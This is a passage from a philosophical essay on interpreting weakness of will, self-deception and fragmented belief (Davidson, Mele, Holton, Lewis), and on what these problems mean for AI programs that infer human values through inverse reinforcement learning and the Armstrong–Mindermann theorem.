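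But we make that last judgement by our own standards of what is worth caring about, just as Grandy's interpreter does. An opponent could say that the shopper really likes the middle item and that her regret is the mistake, because a friend with a table of figures has bullied her out of a harmless taste. This is less far-fetched than quus, since people do get talked out of their tastes. We could test it by leaving the shopper alone for a few months. If she still asks friends for the best value when nobody is pressing her to, and is pleased with the cheap kettles they bring, the opponent has to posit a taste that she never mentions, never plans for and doesn't miss. If she keeps calling her habit silly but goes home happy with the middle kettle every time, the tests conflict, and an interpreter who says she is simply biased has given her words more weight than her pleasure without a reason.

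## Can weakness of will and self-deception be interpreted?

The shopper who calls her habit silly may still think so as she carries the middle-priced kettle to the till. If so, she is showing akrasia, or weakness of will, which is acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best. In a passage of Plato's *Protagoras* quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, Socrates says that nobody who believes a better course is open to him will continue on his present one. An interpreter who follows Davidson seems forced to agree, because charity requires her to find people rational, and she learns what they judge best largely from what they do.

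Self-deception seems even harder to ascribe. Suppose a man knows that his business is failing and persuades himself that it is sound. He seems to believe both that it is failing and that it isn't, but the best evidence that he holds either belief is also evidence that he doesn't hold the other. Davidson thought that people really do act against their judgement and deceive themselves, and in three papers he tried to explain how an interpreter could describe them as doing so.

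### Staying in bed

In "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), Davidson imagines lying in bed after a hard day and remembering that he has not brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, one night will do little harm, and getting up may spoil his sleep. He judges that, all things considered, he would do better to stay in bed. Then he gets up and brushes them. People often think of akrasia as the victory of pleasure over duty, so Davidson chose a case in which duty wins.

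Two plausible principles make the case puzzling. One is that if someone wants to do one thing more than another and thinks he is free to do either, he will do the one he wants more if he does either intentionally. The other is that if he judges it better to do one thing than another, he wants to do it more. Together they imply that Davidson won't get up intentionally.

Davidson's solution compares reasons for acting with evidence about the weather. A falling barometer makes rain almost certain, and a red evening sky makes it almost certain that there will be no rain. Both can be true on the same evening. We contradict ourselves only if we drop the evidence and conclude both that it will almost certainly rain and that it almost certainly won't. Davidson thinks that reasons for acting also support conclusions without settling them. He writes

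pf(a is better than b, r)

for the judgement that r is a reason to favour a over b, where "pf" stands for "prima facie". Let a be staying in bed, b brushing his teeth, and e everything he considers relevant. He judges that pf(a is better than b, e). But the two principles concern unconditional judgements, which mention no reasons, and his unconditional judgement is that b is better than a. There is no contradiction between the two. He does break a rule that Davidson calls the principle of continence, which tells us to do what we judge best in the light of all the available reasons. It corresponds to the requirement of total evidence, the rule that we should believe whatever all our evidence best supports.

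But if we asked Davidson on his way to the bathroom, he might say simply "I'd be better off in bed", with no mention of reasons. On his account he must also judge, without qualification, that getting up is better, and the only evidence for that judgement is that he got up. It would be simpler to weaken the second principle, so that judging something better normally, but not always, makes a person want it more. An interpreter can still learn what he judges best from the many nights on which he acts on his judgement.

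### A cause that is not a reason

"Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) uses a story from Freud in which a man has a reason for each thing he does. Walking in a park, he stumbles on a branch, thinks it may hurt someone and throws it into a hedge. On the tram home he realises it may be sticking out of the hedge and be just as dangerous, so he goes back and puts the branch where he found it.

Now suppose he had judged that the danger did not justify the time and trouble of going back, but had gone back anyway. Davidson says that the man's wish to move the branch then affects his decision twice. He weighs it against other considerations and finds that they outweigh it. The wish also makes him ignore his own principle of acting on what he judges best overall. It gives him a motive for ignoring the principle but no reason to reject it. Davidson calls this a mental cause that is not a reason for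 what it causes. A simpler example is a young man who believes that he has shapely calves because he wishes he had them. His wish explains the belief without supporting it.

Such causes present the interpreter with a dilemma. If she describes the wish as a mere force acting on the man, she has explained an event but not a piece of irrationality. If she describes it as a wish, she expects it to make sense of what it causes, and it doesn't. Davidson points out that this problem doesn't arise between two people. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he grows a beautiful flower because he wants you to enter his garden, and you enter because you crave a look at it. His wish caused your craving without being a reason for it. He suggests that parts of one mind can affect each other in the same way. One part of the man in the park contains his sober judgement and another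 his intention to go back, each along with what supports it. Each part is more consistent than the whole man, so each is easier to interpret charitably.

"Deception and Division" (1986) applies this to Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor is discouraging. He knows the examiner and trusts his own charm, but he is aware that his evidence as a whole points to failure. The thought is so painful that he sets out to believe that he will pass, perhaps by dwelling on the good signs and pushing the bad ones into the background. Davidson thinks that in central cases like this one Carlos remains aware of the evidence against him, because that awareness keeps him trying to believe he will pass.

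Davidson holds that Carlos can believe he will pass and also believe he won't, though he can't believe the plain contradiction "I will pass and I won't". If we count any credence above one half as a belief, no consistent set of credences includes both beliefs, because credences in a statement and its negation should add up to 1. But Carlos could have a credence of 0.7 that he will pass in one part of his mind and 0.2 in another. The two parts share nearly everything else he believes about cars, tests and examiners. The boundary between them stops him from applying the requirement of total evidence to his hopeful belief.

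Unlike Carlos, people can miss the obvious without deceiving themselves. After a morning's search for cheetahs in Kenya, Davidson remarked to his companion that their guide had a high voice, wore a skirt and had an odd name for a man, Helen. He had not realised that the guide was a woman, but this was self-deception only if he had considered that possibility and rejected it.

### Are the parts people too?

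If one part of Carlos hides the truth from another, the first part seems to need beliefs about the second and a plan for managing it. The interpreter then has two people to interpret, and either of them might deceive itself. Davidson replies that the parts are not agents. On his account, they overlap, nobody discovers them by introspection, and the boundary between them lies where one mental state causes another without being a reason for it.

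This avoids the regress, but the division then explains little. Carlos's fear of failure causes him to disregard what his evidence shows, and saying that a boundary separates the fear from the evidence only describes that failure again. There would also be boundaries throughout ordinary thought, even where nothing is irrational. Davidson notes that someone may recall a name by humming a tune, which causes the memory without being a reason for it.

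The philosopher John Heil argues that we can explain akrasia without dividing the mind. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, which disagrees with Heil, describes his example of Wayne, who insults a student against his own better judgement. Heil seems right about this kind of case. To judge that he should not insult the student, all things considered, Wayne must already have weighed his anger against his other reasons, and Davidson himself says that this requires them to be in the same part of the mind. Wayne's anger can be stronger than he thinks it should be without belonging to a separate part. The case for dividing Carlos's mind is better, because his two beliefs could not survive if he considered them together.

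A second worry is that an interpreter who divides the mind into enough parts could make anyone rational. She could say that one part of the shopper wants good value, another wants the middle kettle, and whichever part was in charge chose well. The remedy is to require predictions, as it was for the desires that Piper's interpreter could invent for every act. Suppose that on 18 of 20 evenings a man smoked if he was in company and did not if he was alone. An interpreter who says only that one part or the other was in charge can do no better than give even odds each evening. A second interpreter says that company brings out the part that wants to smoke, and expects this rule to hold nine times in ten. The man's record is about 1,500 times as probable on the second interpretation as on the first. This gives the second some support, even after a discount for choosing company from many possible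 triggers.

### Self-deception without a plan

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *self deception* distinguishes the paradox of how a person can hold contradictory beliefs from the paradox of how she can intend to deceive herself without making the intention ineffective. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argues that both arise from modelling self-deception on deliberately deceiving someone else. But deceiving someone can also mean just causing them to believe something false. Mele once deceived his son in this sense by telling him, in good faith, that his keys were on the desk when they were not.

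The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Edna, who believes, against strong evidence, that her husband Ed is not having an affair. It seems more likely that her wish for him to be faithful affected how she treated the evidence, so that she never concluded he was having one, than that she reached that conclusion and then set out to make herself think otherwise. People testing a hypothesis tend to look for cases that confirm it, and vivid evidence influences them more than dull evidence, even when they don't care about the answer. A wish can affect which hypothesis Edna tests and which memories seem vivid to her, and these ordinary habits can then produce a false belief without her planning it.

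Mele supports this with an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, published in 1987. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease associated with cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, the difference was much smaller and in the opposite direction. When the reported dangers were modest, the women who consumed a lot were no less convinced than the others. The threatened women may have looked harder for flaws in the article or read it less carefully. The experiment does not show which, or rule out that some of them found it convincing at first, but its results can be explained without supposing that the women intended to deceive themselves.

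If Carlos is like these women, he has one false belief that a wish helped to produce, and the interpreter does not need to divide his mind. She can test this by watching what else he does. If he tells everyone that he will pass but changes the subject when his instructor appears and keeps putting off buying a car, part of him may still expect to fail. But a single credence of 0.6 that he will pass, together with a dread of bad news, might explain all of this. She should therefore begin with Mele's account, and divide Carlos's mind only if no single credence fits both what he says and what he plans.

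### Broken resolutions

The philosopher Richard Holton distinguishes akrasia from weakness of will. In his example, a man is convinced that he should give up meat but goes on eating it. If the man has never intended to stop, he is akratic, but Holton doubts that we would call him weak-willed. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and gives in to every steak, we would. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) quotes Holton's claim that in the central cases people "fail to act on their intentions", and adds that he counts people as weak-willed only if they should not have changed their intention. According to a review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defines a resolution as an intention to do something together with a further intention not to abandon the first when the expected temptation comes.

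Broken resolutions are easier to interpret than akrasia. When the steak arrives, the man may decide that one more will do no harm, and so act on his judgement as he eats. Davidson thought inconsistency over time is not puzzling in the way that inconsistency at a single moment is. But the interpreter still has to judge whether the man should have kept his resolution, since he may be right to reconsider if his doctor has just told him he needs more iron. So Holton's account also relies on a standard of what is reasonable.

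It is not clear whether people ordinarily use "weakness of will" to mean akrasia or the breaking of a resolution. The experiments in *What in the world is weakness of will?* suggest that the ordinary notion is a loose cluster, and that several factors affect whether people apply it. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) argues that akrasia is the more basic failure, and that a broken resolution is an unsuccessful attempt to deal with it. The interpreter does not have to settle this, but she needs to know which failure she is looking for, because the two require different evidence. She can discover a broken resolution from a record of what someone decided and did, but to discover akrasia she has to know what he thought as he acted.

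### Beliefs in fragments

People can have conflicting beliefs without any motive for them. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), Lewis recalls that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east and west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north and south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had no wish for any of this to be true. He explains that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Andy Egan argues in "Seeing and Believing" (2008) that such fragmentation can even be useful. If people automatically believe what they seem to perceive and correct mistakes only later, keeping some beliefs apart limits the damage from false ones.

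Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop the idea in "Fragmentation and Information Access" (in *The Fragmented Mind*, 2021). They think we should say what information is available to a person for which purposes, rather than simply list the information she has. Someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt", yet agree at once that "dreamt" is one. We could say that Carlos has a credence of 0.7 in passing when he talks to friends and 0.2 when he decides whether to buy a car.

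This improves on Davidson's division, because the fragments come with conditions under which each guides behaviour, so an interpreter can test them. It has the same weakness if the interpreter allows a new fragment for every occasion. It also leaves open what a person thinks about a question that no single fragment covers. If someone had asked Lewis to draw a map of the street and the railway, he would have had to give up one of his three beliefs, but there may have been no fact beforehand about which.

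### What does a divided person want?

Similar conflicts arise between desires. Suppose the smoker judges on Sunday that he would be better off without cigarettes and resolves to quit. On Friday he smokes at a party, although he still thinks he shouldn't. There are at least four possible accounts of what he wants.

| What he wants | Ground for saying so | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| To smoke | it is what he chose | he thought it the worse choice |
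| To stop | it is his judgement in the light of all his reasons (Davidson) | the judgement may reflect other people's values |
| To stop | he resolved to, and had no good reason to reconsider (Holton) | the resolution may have been foolish |
| To smoke in company and otherwise to stop | different desires guide him in different situations (fragmentation) | it does not tell a friend how to help him |

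Mele's account adds an earlier step. If the smoker's desire for a cigarette has led him to persuade himself that cigarettes at parties are harmless, the interpreter can ask what he would want without that belief.

Davidson's and Holton's views agree here, but they can differ. A man may judge on Friday that his resolution not to smoke was a mistake, and light a cigarette without guilt. He satisfies Davidson's principle of continence, but Holton would ask whether he had good grounds for changing his mind.

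An agent's judgements and resolutions are not always the best guide to what the agent wants. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn thinks he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but finds that he can't. Bennett's "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974) describes this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck acts against his judgement, but his loyalty to Jim seems at least as much his own as the rules he grew up with. An interpreter who assumed that he wants what he judges best would misunderstand him.

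She also can't solve the problem by discarding every desire that has a non-rational cause. Davidson observes that people who disapprove of one of their own desires sometimes succeed in changing it. As in cases of irrationality, the cause of the change is not a reason from the point of view of the old desire, yet we admire such people. If the smoker eventually loses his wish to smoke because he was ashamed of it, we would not say that the shame distorted what he really wanted.

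What the smoker does to control his future behaviour is one kind of evidence that does not depend on his opinions about himself. If on Sundays he gives away his cigarettes and asks his friends to refuse him any on Fridays, but on Fridays he never does anything to prevent himself from stopping, that is a reason to side with the wish to stop. It is not conclusive, since Huck might have tried just as hard to protect himself from his own kindness.

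## What these theories imply for machines that learn human values

Some researchers in artificial intelligence want to build value learners, programs that would infer what people want from their behaviour and then act on the result. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a program learns to behave in ways that score highly. In the inverse method, the program starts with a person's behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. To do this, it needs a model of how people turn goals into choices.

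### From choices to goals

A model on which people always choose the best option would break down at the first slip. The usual model, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, is Boltzmann rationality, which makes better options more likely but not certain. The probability that a person makes choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", EU is expected utility, and β measures how reliably she chooses well. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to take the best option.

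Suppose a program applies this model, with β = 0.1, to the shopper who always buys the middle-priced kettle. The program is given the value of each kettle to her, which is 30 for the cheapest, 20 for the middle one and 10 for the most expensive. The model predicts that she will choose the middle kettle about a quarter of the time, but she chooses it on all ten visits. If being in the middle is itself worth 15 to her, the model predicts that she will choose it 59 per cent of the time, which makes her ten choices nearly 7,000 times as probable. So the program will infer that she likes middle-priced things, even if she is only biased towards the middle option.

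The model allows for random slips but not for a bias that always pulls the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that repeated mistakes therefore distort the inference. Programmers could add a list of known biases to the model, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the list would omit any bias psychologists have not yet discovered. Rohin Shah and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a program could learn people's biases along with their preferences, but this raises the problem of which behaviour to count as bias.

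### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns her goals into behaviour, biases included. They prove that even if the learner already knows what she would do in every situation, every reward function fits her behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces exactly her behaviour whatever the reward function is.

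They contrast this with two ambiguities that researchers already knew about. Doubling every reward leaves the same choices best, so that ambiguity is benign. Two reward functions may also recommend the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another, which is ordinary underdetermination, and watching the person in more environments can resolve it. No further observation can resolve the ambiguity between goals and planners. All four of these accounts predict the shopper's purchases equally well:

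| What the shopper wants | How she turns goals into choices |
|---|---|
| Good value | sensibly, except that middle prices attract her |
| Bad value | she does for any goal what the biased bargain-hunter would do for its opposite |
| To do exactly what she does, choice by choice | she always takes the option that satisfies her most at once |
| Nothing | she behaves in one fixed way, whatever her goals |

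The second account is like explaining a chess champion's play by saying that she wants to lose but always picks the move least likely to make her lose.

Scientists often prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Any account of the shopper's goals and planner generates her behaviour, so the shortest program for her behaviour can't be much longer than the shortest program for any such account. A few extra instructions turn a program for her behaviour into the account on which she wants nothing, or the one on which she wants to do exactly what she does. These two accounts are therefore about as simple as any other.

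Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is much longer, because it has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. For example, in one experiment people's willingness to pay for goods varied with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a bias that affects behaviour also lengthens the shortest program for that behaviour. If that program works by representing what the shopper wants and where she goes wrong, the sensible account could be the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann argue against this qualitatively, noting for instance that philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple method for separating goals from errors, but they offer no proof.

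The account on which she wants bad value does not depend on the conjecture. We can get it by reversing both the goal and the planner in the sensible account, which takes only a few symbols. Even a few symbols could matter, because the usual way of turning length into probability halves an account's prior probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits would make it about 1,000 times less probable. But an instruction to find the lowest score need not be longer than an instruction to find the highest, so simplicity gives no reliable reason to prefer the account on which she wants good value.

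Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner needs "normative assumptions" about goals or planners that it cannot deduce from observation. They add that people must already share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

### The learner's version of translation and charity

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem with Hume's principle that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone. They do not mention Quine, Davidson, Lewis or Dennett, but the theorem has parallels with the work of all four, most closely Quine's. The learner's model of how a person chooses corresponds to Quine's analytical hypotheses, since behaviour supports a claim about the person's goals only through such a model, and a change in the model can offset a change in the goals so that the predicted behaviour stays the same.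 But the theorem does not establish indeterminacy. Armstrong and Mindermann write as if the person has a definite reward function that the learner can't identify. To conclude that the person has no definite reward function, we would need a further premise like Quine's, that only behaviour, or only physical facts that leave the choice between accounts open, could make an account correct.

Boltzmann rationality resembles the half of Davidson's charity that requires coherence. It rules out the interpretation that the shopper wants bad value, because she would then regularly make the choices that the model treats as least likely. Basic inverse reinforcement learning also includes an extreme form of the other half, correspondence, because the program uses its own model of the environment as the person's beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025)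 gives an example of the problem this causes. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it. A program that assumes he knows what is in the can must infer that he wants anchovies.

Bayesian theory of mind, a method from cognitive science, treats a person's beliefs, as well as his desires, as unknown. A program using this method applies Bayes' rule to combinations of beliefs and desires, so earlier evidence that he hates anchovies makes it more probable that he has made a mistake. This replaces the assumption that his beliefs are true with something closer to Grandy's principle of humanity.

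De Font-Reaulx extends the method to goals that people never act on. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin surely wants, such as staying healthy. On his account, the value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the value of the changes it makes to the chances of other things the person cares about. Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes that vaccination will cut her risk from 40 to 10 per cent. Vaccination lowers her expected loss from 40 to 10, so it is worth 30 to her. A record showing only that she finds vaccination rewarding gives a program no basis for predicting that she would also welcome a pill that prevents flu.

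Reasoning from one goal to another is a real gain, because it gives a program a way to generalise. But it depends on the same charitable assumption, that Miriam pursues her goals sensibly. If flu is worth +100 to her, the same calculation makes vaccination worth −30, and she will still get vaccinated if she always picks the worst option. We can't rule this account out by reasoning from one goal to another unless we already assume that she is sensible.

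### Does the simplicity result count against Lewis and Dennett?

The result doesn't threaten Lewis, because although he gave weight to naturalness, which favours simple contents, he never relied on simplicity alone. Naturalness already counts against the desire to do exactly what one does, which is as gerrymandered as grue when spelled out choice by choice. It doesn't favour wanting good value over wanting bad value, but the Rationalization Principle does, because a woman who wants bad value has no good reason to hunt for bargains. The shopper who wants nothing satisfies that principle, since all her options are equally good for her, but she fails Lewis's test of charity because nobody with an ordinary human life wants nothing. Lewis's principles are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. Their theorem supports him to the extent that it shows why an interpreter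 needs more than a good fit and a short description.

Rane, Ho and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that what a person can value depends on the concepts she uses, so a machine has to represent a situation as people do before it can learn their values. This problem is close to the one Lewis raised about grue. Suppose a program that classifies things as grue or not grue learns that a shopper likes green kettles. It may predict that she will also like a blue kettle that nobody examines before 2100. Lewis would object that grue is an unnatural property, while Rane and colleagues need only object that the shopper doesn't use that concept. Their objection is easier to defend and probably the better guide for a value learner, since people may care about things that form no natural class.

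Dennett is more vulnerable to this problem because he explains real patterns by compression. We can describe the shopper as wanting good value and getting it, or as wanting bad value and always failing to get it. Both descriptions compress her behaviour almost equally well, so if compression settled what someone wants, she would want good value and bad value at once. Dennett can reply that the intentional stance means treating someone as a rational agent, which rules out describing her as always failing at her own goals. He could also treat the desire to do exactly what one does like the lectern's supposed desire to stay put, since we must already know the behaviour to state the desire. These are good replies, but they rely on rationality and usefulness rather than compression.

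Dennett also stresses that the intentional stance saves calculation, so he might want to measure a program's running time as well as its length. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not remove the problem either. An account on which the shopper wants nothing can include whatever procedure predicts her behaviour fastest. If that procedure works out which kettle is the best value and then adjusts for her tendency to choose the middle price, Dennett could fairly say that the account still contains her desire for good value under another name.

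### Looking inside the head

Armstrong and Mindermann consider the realist's remedy, which is to look at the procedure in the agent's head. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which beats everything he could have except four tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. Her action is the same either way, but the procedure in her head might show which she wants. If it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above a half, that would suggest she wants money. If it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below a half, she is probably trying to lose.

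They add that this works only if the parts of the procedure mean what we take them to mean. A state that we label "chance of winning" might be a chance of losing, and then a player whose procedure calls when the figure is high wants to lose. To find out, we would have to look at what causes the state and what it affects elsewhere in Alice's life, and interpret those causes and effects too. A realist faces the same question about what Fodor's inner words mean.

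*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) connects radical interpretation with AI, but it concerns people interpreting machines. Chalmers contrasts Davidson's interpreter, who has only behaviour, with Lewis's, who has all the physical facts, and proposes a third project that starts from the facts about a system's computation. He describes a network trained to play the board game Othello, whose internal activity researchers could use to tell which squares held black tiles. When they altered that activity to represent a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. The researchers therefore used both the information the state carried and its effects, the two kinds of evidence that Chalmers finds in most theories of mental content.

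A machine that learns human values has much less information than Lewis's interpreter. Chalmers notes that nobody knows enough about a human brain to carry out Lewis's project in real life, whereas researchers can know almost everything about a neural network's computation. The learner in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem has complete information about a person's behaviour but, unlike Lewis's interpreter, none about their inner workings. An actual learner has only a sample of the behaviour. The theorem therefore does not show that Lewis's interpreter would fail, and a practical failure to identify someone's goals would not show that the person has no definite goals.

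### What language adds

Davidson's interpreter has another advantage over a program that only watches people shop, because he can use what they say. LaCroix (2022) argues in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that no machine can reliably share our values without language. He starts from cases where one person acts for another, such as an estate agent who wants a quick sale when the homeowner wants the best price. LaCroix thinks such problems arise mainly because one side has information the other lacks. To solve them, people need to communicate, and the harder the problem, the more they must be able to convey. Human language is uniquely suited to this because a limited vocabulary can produce unlimited messages.

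LaCroix's argument applies better to a value learner that pursues whatever reward function it infers than to an estate agent, who may know exactly what the homeowner wants and not care. For such a learner, the missing information is the main obstacle. LaCroix claims only that language is necessary. It is not sufficient, because speech is behaviour and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers it too. When the shopper says "I want good value", a perverse interpreter can hold that she wants bad value, wants her friend to know this, and has picked the words least likely to tell him. To rule this out, the learner needs something like Lewis's principle that people normally say what they believe.

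Programs trained on human writing may acquire such principles without anyone stating them. To predict how a novel or a letter continues, a program has to anticipate sentences such as "She only bought it because she thought it was a bargain", which show how people ordinarily ascribe beliefs and desires. *Figuring out what Alice wants* suggests that researchers could extract the normative assumptions people already make when they interpret one another, which are similar from person to person, and build them into a value learner. Researchers would then not need to work out the right assumptions from first principles. In effect, this proposal applies Grandy's principle of humanity to engineering. The value learner would also acquire people's shared mistakes about one another, including the tendency to attribute harm to malice when poor reasoning would explain it.

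Recent evidence bears only indirectly on whether language models have acquired these ordinary assumptions. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that language models make decisions as consistent, rational agents that care about outcomes, and that they do not replicate human thinking. Grandy's interpreter predicts others by using himself as the model. A language model that did this would expect people to be more rational than they are, and might mistake the shopper's bias for a taste. It could instead rely on what it has learned about people from text. The study does not show which method models use, because it tested how they make decisions, not how they interpret others.

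*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models' choices in games to estimate what they prefer and how imperfectly they choose. On most measures this works better than assuming that they plan and choose almost perfectly. Tasks designed to elicit the models' preferences suggested more concern for others and for the environment than their choices in the games did. The results support separating goals from errors in practice. However, predicting choices can't show that the estimated goals are the real ones, since the rival accounts in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem predict the same choices. People's errors may also be much harder to model than those of language models.

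### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a program that correctly identified all the shopper's preferences would still not know her values. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking of kettles omits why she finds the cheap one stingy or the expensive one showy. She may also have no common scale for comparing thrift with dignity, whereas a reward function puts everything on one scale. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

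The criticism applies more to reward functions than to the theories of Davidson and Lewis. Davidson's "pro attitudes" include moral views and social conventions, and his interpreter wants to know what the shopper saw in an action as well as how she ranked it. But Davidson and Lewis both used utilities to describe what people want, and neither gave an interpreter much help with values that are hard to compare.

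Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people it affects would negotiate these standards. The system would then have to infer less about each person. But people would have to state the standards in words, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that even a clear principle may not determine what to do in a particular case. For example, a standard might require an assistant to respect a user's considered wishes. If the smoker asks it on Friday to order cigarettes, it still has to interpret him to know whether his considered wish is this one or the one he expressed on Sunday.

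## Why interpretations that predict equally well diverge when acted on

Suppose an assistant program knows only about a smoker's purchases. He buys a packet of cigarettes whenever it costs less than 12, and never when it costs more. He may be a willing smoker, to whom a packet is worth 12. Or he may be a reluctant one, who would be 8 worse off with even a free packet but feels a craving that pushes him to buy as strongly as a gain of 20 would. Both interpretations predict the same purchases at every price. An assistant that assumes he is willing will order him a packet at 10 and count this as a gain of 2. If he is reluctant, the order leaves him 18 worse off, and the assistant should instead have thrown out the cigarettes he already had.

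The two interpretations predict the same purchases because each combines a different desire with a craving that makes up the difference. The assistant needs both the desire and the craving to predict what he will do, but it acts only on the desire when it helps him, because reproducing a smoker's cravings doesn't help him. If the assistant overestimates the desire by 20 and underestimates the craving by 20, the errors cancel in its predictions, but only the error about the desire affects its help.

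In 2015, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He called the task of finding a reasonable approximation to what she wants from this table the "easy goal inference problem", and he thought it was wide open. Better prediction can't help, because the table is already perfect, and a machine that follows it will only do what she would have done. To do better, the machine needs an account of her mistakes, and that account determines which parts of her behaviour it keeps. Christiano doubted that such an account would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He also thought that cognitive science was more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

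Imitation is easier because it can work even with a false account of what people want. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone who only wants a machine to copy a skilled driver need not care whether the goals it infers are the driver's real ones. According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), direct imitation works well when there is plenty of data and new situations resemble old ones.

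Robotics has a similar gap between prediction and use, even where nobody is trying to infer values. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to drive on a motorway and to take objects from people, with various models of human behaviour as the robots' partners. Robots trained with models that matched real behaviour more closely did not consistently perform better.

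### A helper with its own estimate of the risk

False beliefs can hide an error about desires just as a habit can. Karla's ranking of news about the bridge fitted both a pessimist, who thinks a collapse fairly likely and minds it somewhat, and an optimist, who thinks it very unlikely and minds it enormously. Suppose a helper has to decide on her behalf whether the builders should rush. If they don't, the bridge will certainly open late (Y). If they do, it will collapse in testing (Z) with a chance of q and otherwise open on time (X). The pessimist's utilities for X, Y and Z are 1, −0.2 and −3, so rushing is better for her when

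(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−3) > −0.2,

which means that q is below 0.30. With the optimist's utilities of 0.77, −0.21 and −30, q has to be below about 0.03. If the helper's engineers put the risk at 10 per cent, it will tell the builders to rush if it takes Karla for a pessimist, and to wait if it takes her for an optimist.

Karla would choose to rush on either interpretation. Given that the bridge either opens on time or collapses, the pessimist's credence in a collapse is 20 per cent and the optimist's is 2 per cent, and each figure is below that person's limit. The interpretations agree about her choice because each attributes beliefs to her that suit the desires it attributes. The helper's estimate of 10 per cent falls between the two limits, so the helper would rush if acting on the pessimist's desires but not if acting on the optimist's.

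The helper could offer Karla gambles with stated chances. If she accepts a 10 per cent risk of a collapse to avoid a delay, she seems to be the pessimist, but an optimist would also accept if she privately thought the risk was below 1 per cent. We can therefore tell the interpretations apart only if Karla believes the stated chance. A die that she has rolled many times would be better for this than an engineer's estimate. If she accepted a gamble on the die, we could keep the optimistic interpretation only by saying that she thinks a six less likely whenever a six would mean a collapse. People do engage in wishful thinking, but charity counts against ascribing this much of it.

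### From harmless differences to reversed goals

How much harm a helper can do by choosing the wrong interpretation depends on how the interpretations differ. Doubling all of a person's utilities changes no decision. A learner that misjudges β, which measures how reliably a person chooses well, gets only the scale of the utilities wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β.

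Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified another change to a person's rewards that doesn't alter which behaviour is best. It assigns a number to each place she can be. Each move then earns an extra reward equal to her discount factor times the number of the place she reaches, minus the number of the place she leaves. The discount factor is how much a reward one step later is worth compared with one now. Suppose it is 0.9 for a woman who walks home over a bridge. On one interpretation, she cares only about getting home, which is worth 10 to her. On another, the bridge also has the number 5,000 and every other place has 0, so she gains an extra 4,500 by reaching the bridge and loses 5,000 by leaving it. She leaves one step later, so the loss counts as 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500 and cancels the gain. Ng and colleagues showed that, without more knowledge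 of the environment, only changes of this kind and changes of scale are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour the same.

But if the helper uses a discount factor of 0.89, the penalty for leaving the bridge is only 4,450. Each crossing is then worth 50, five times as much as getting home, and the helper will have her walk back and forth over the bridge all day.

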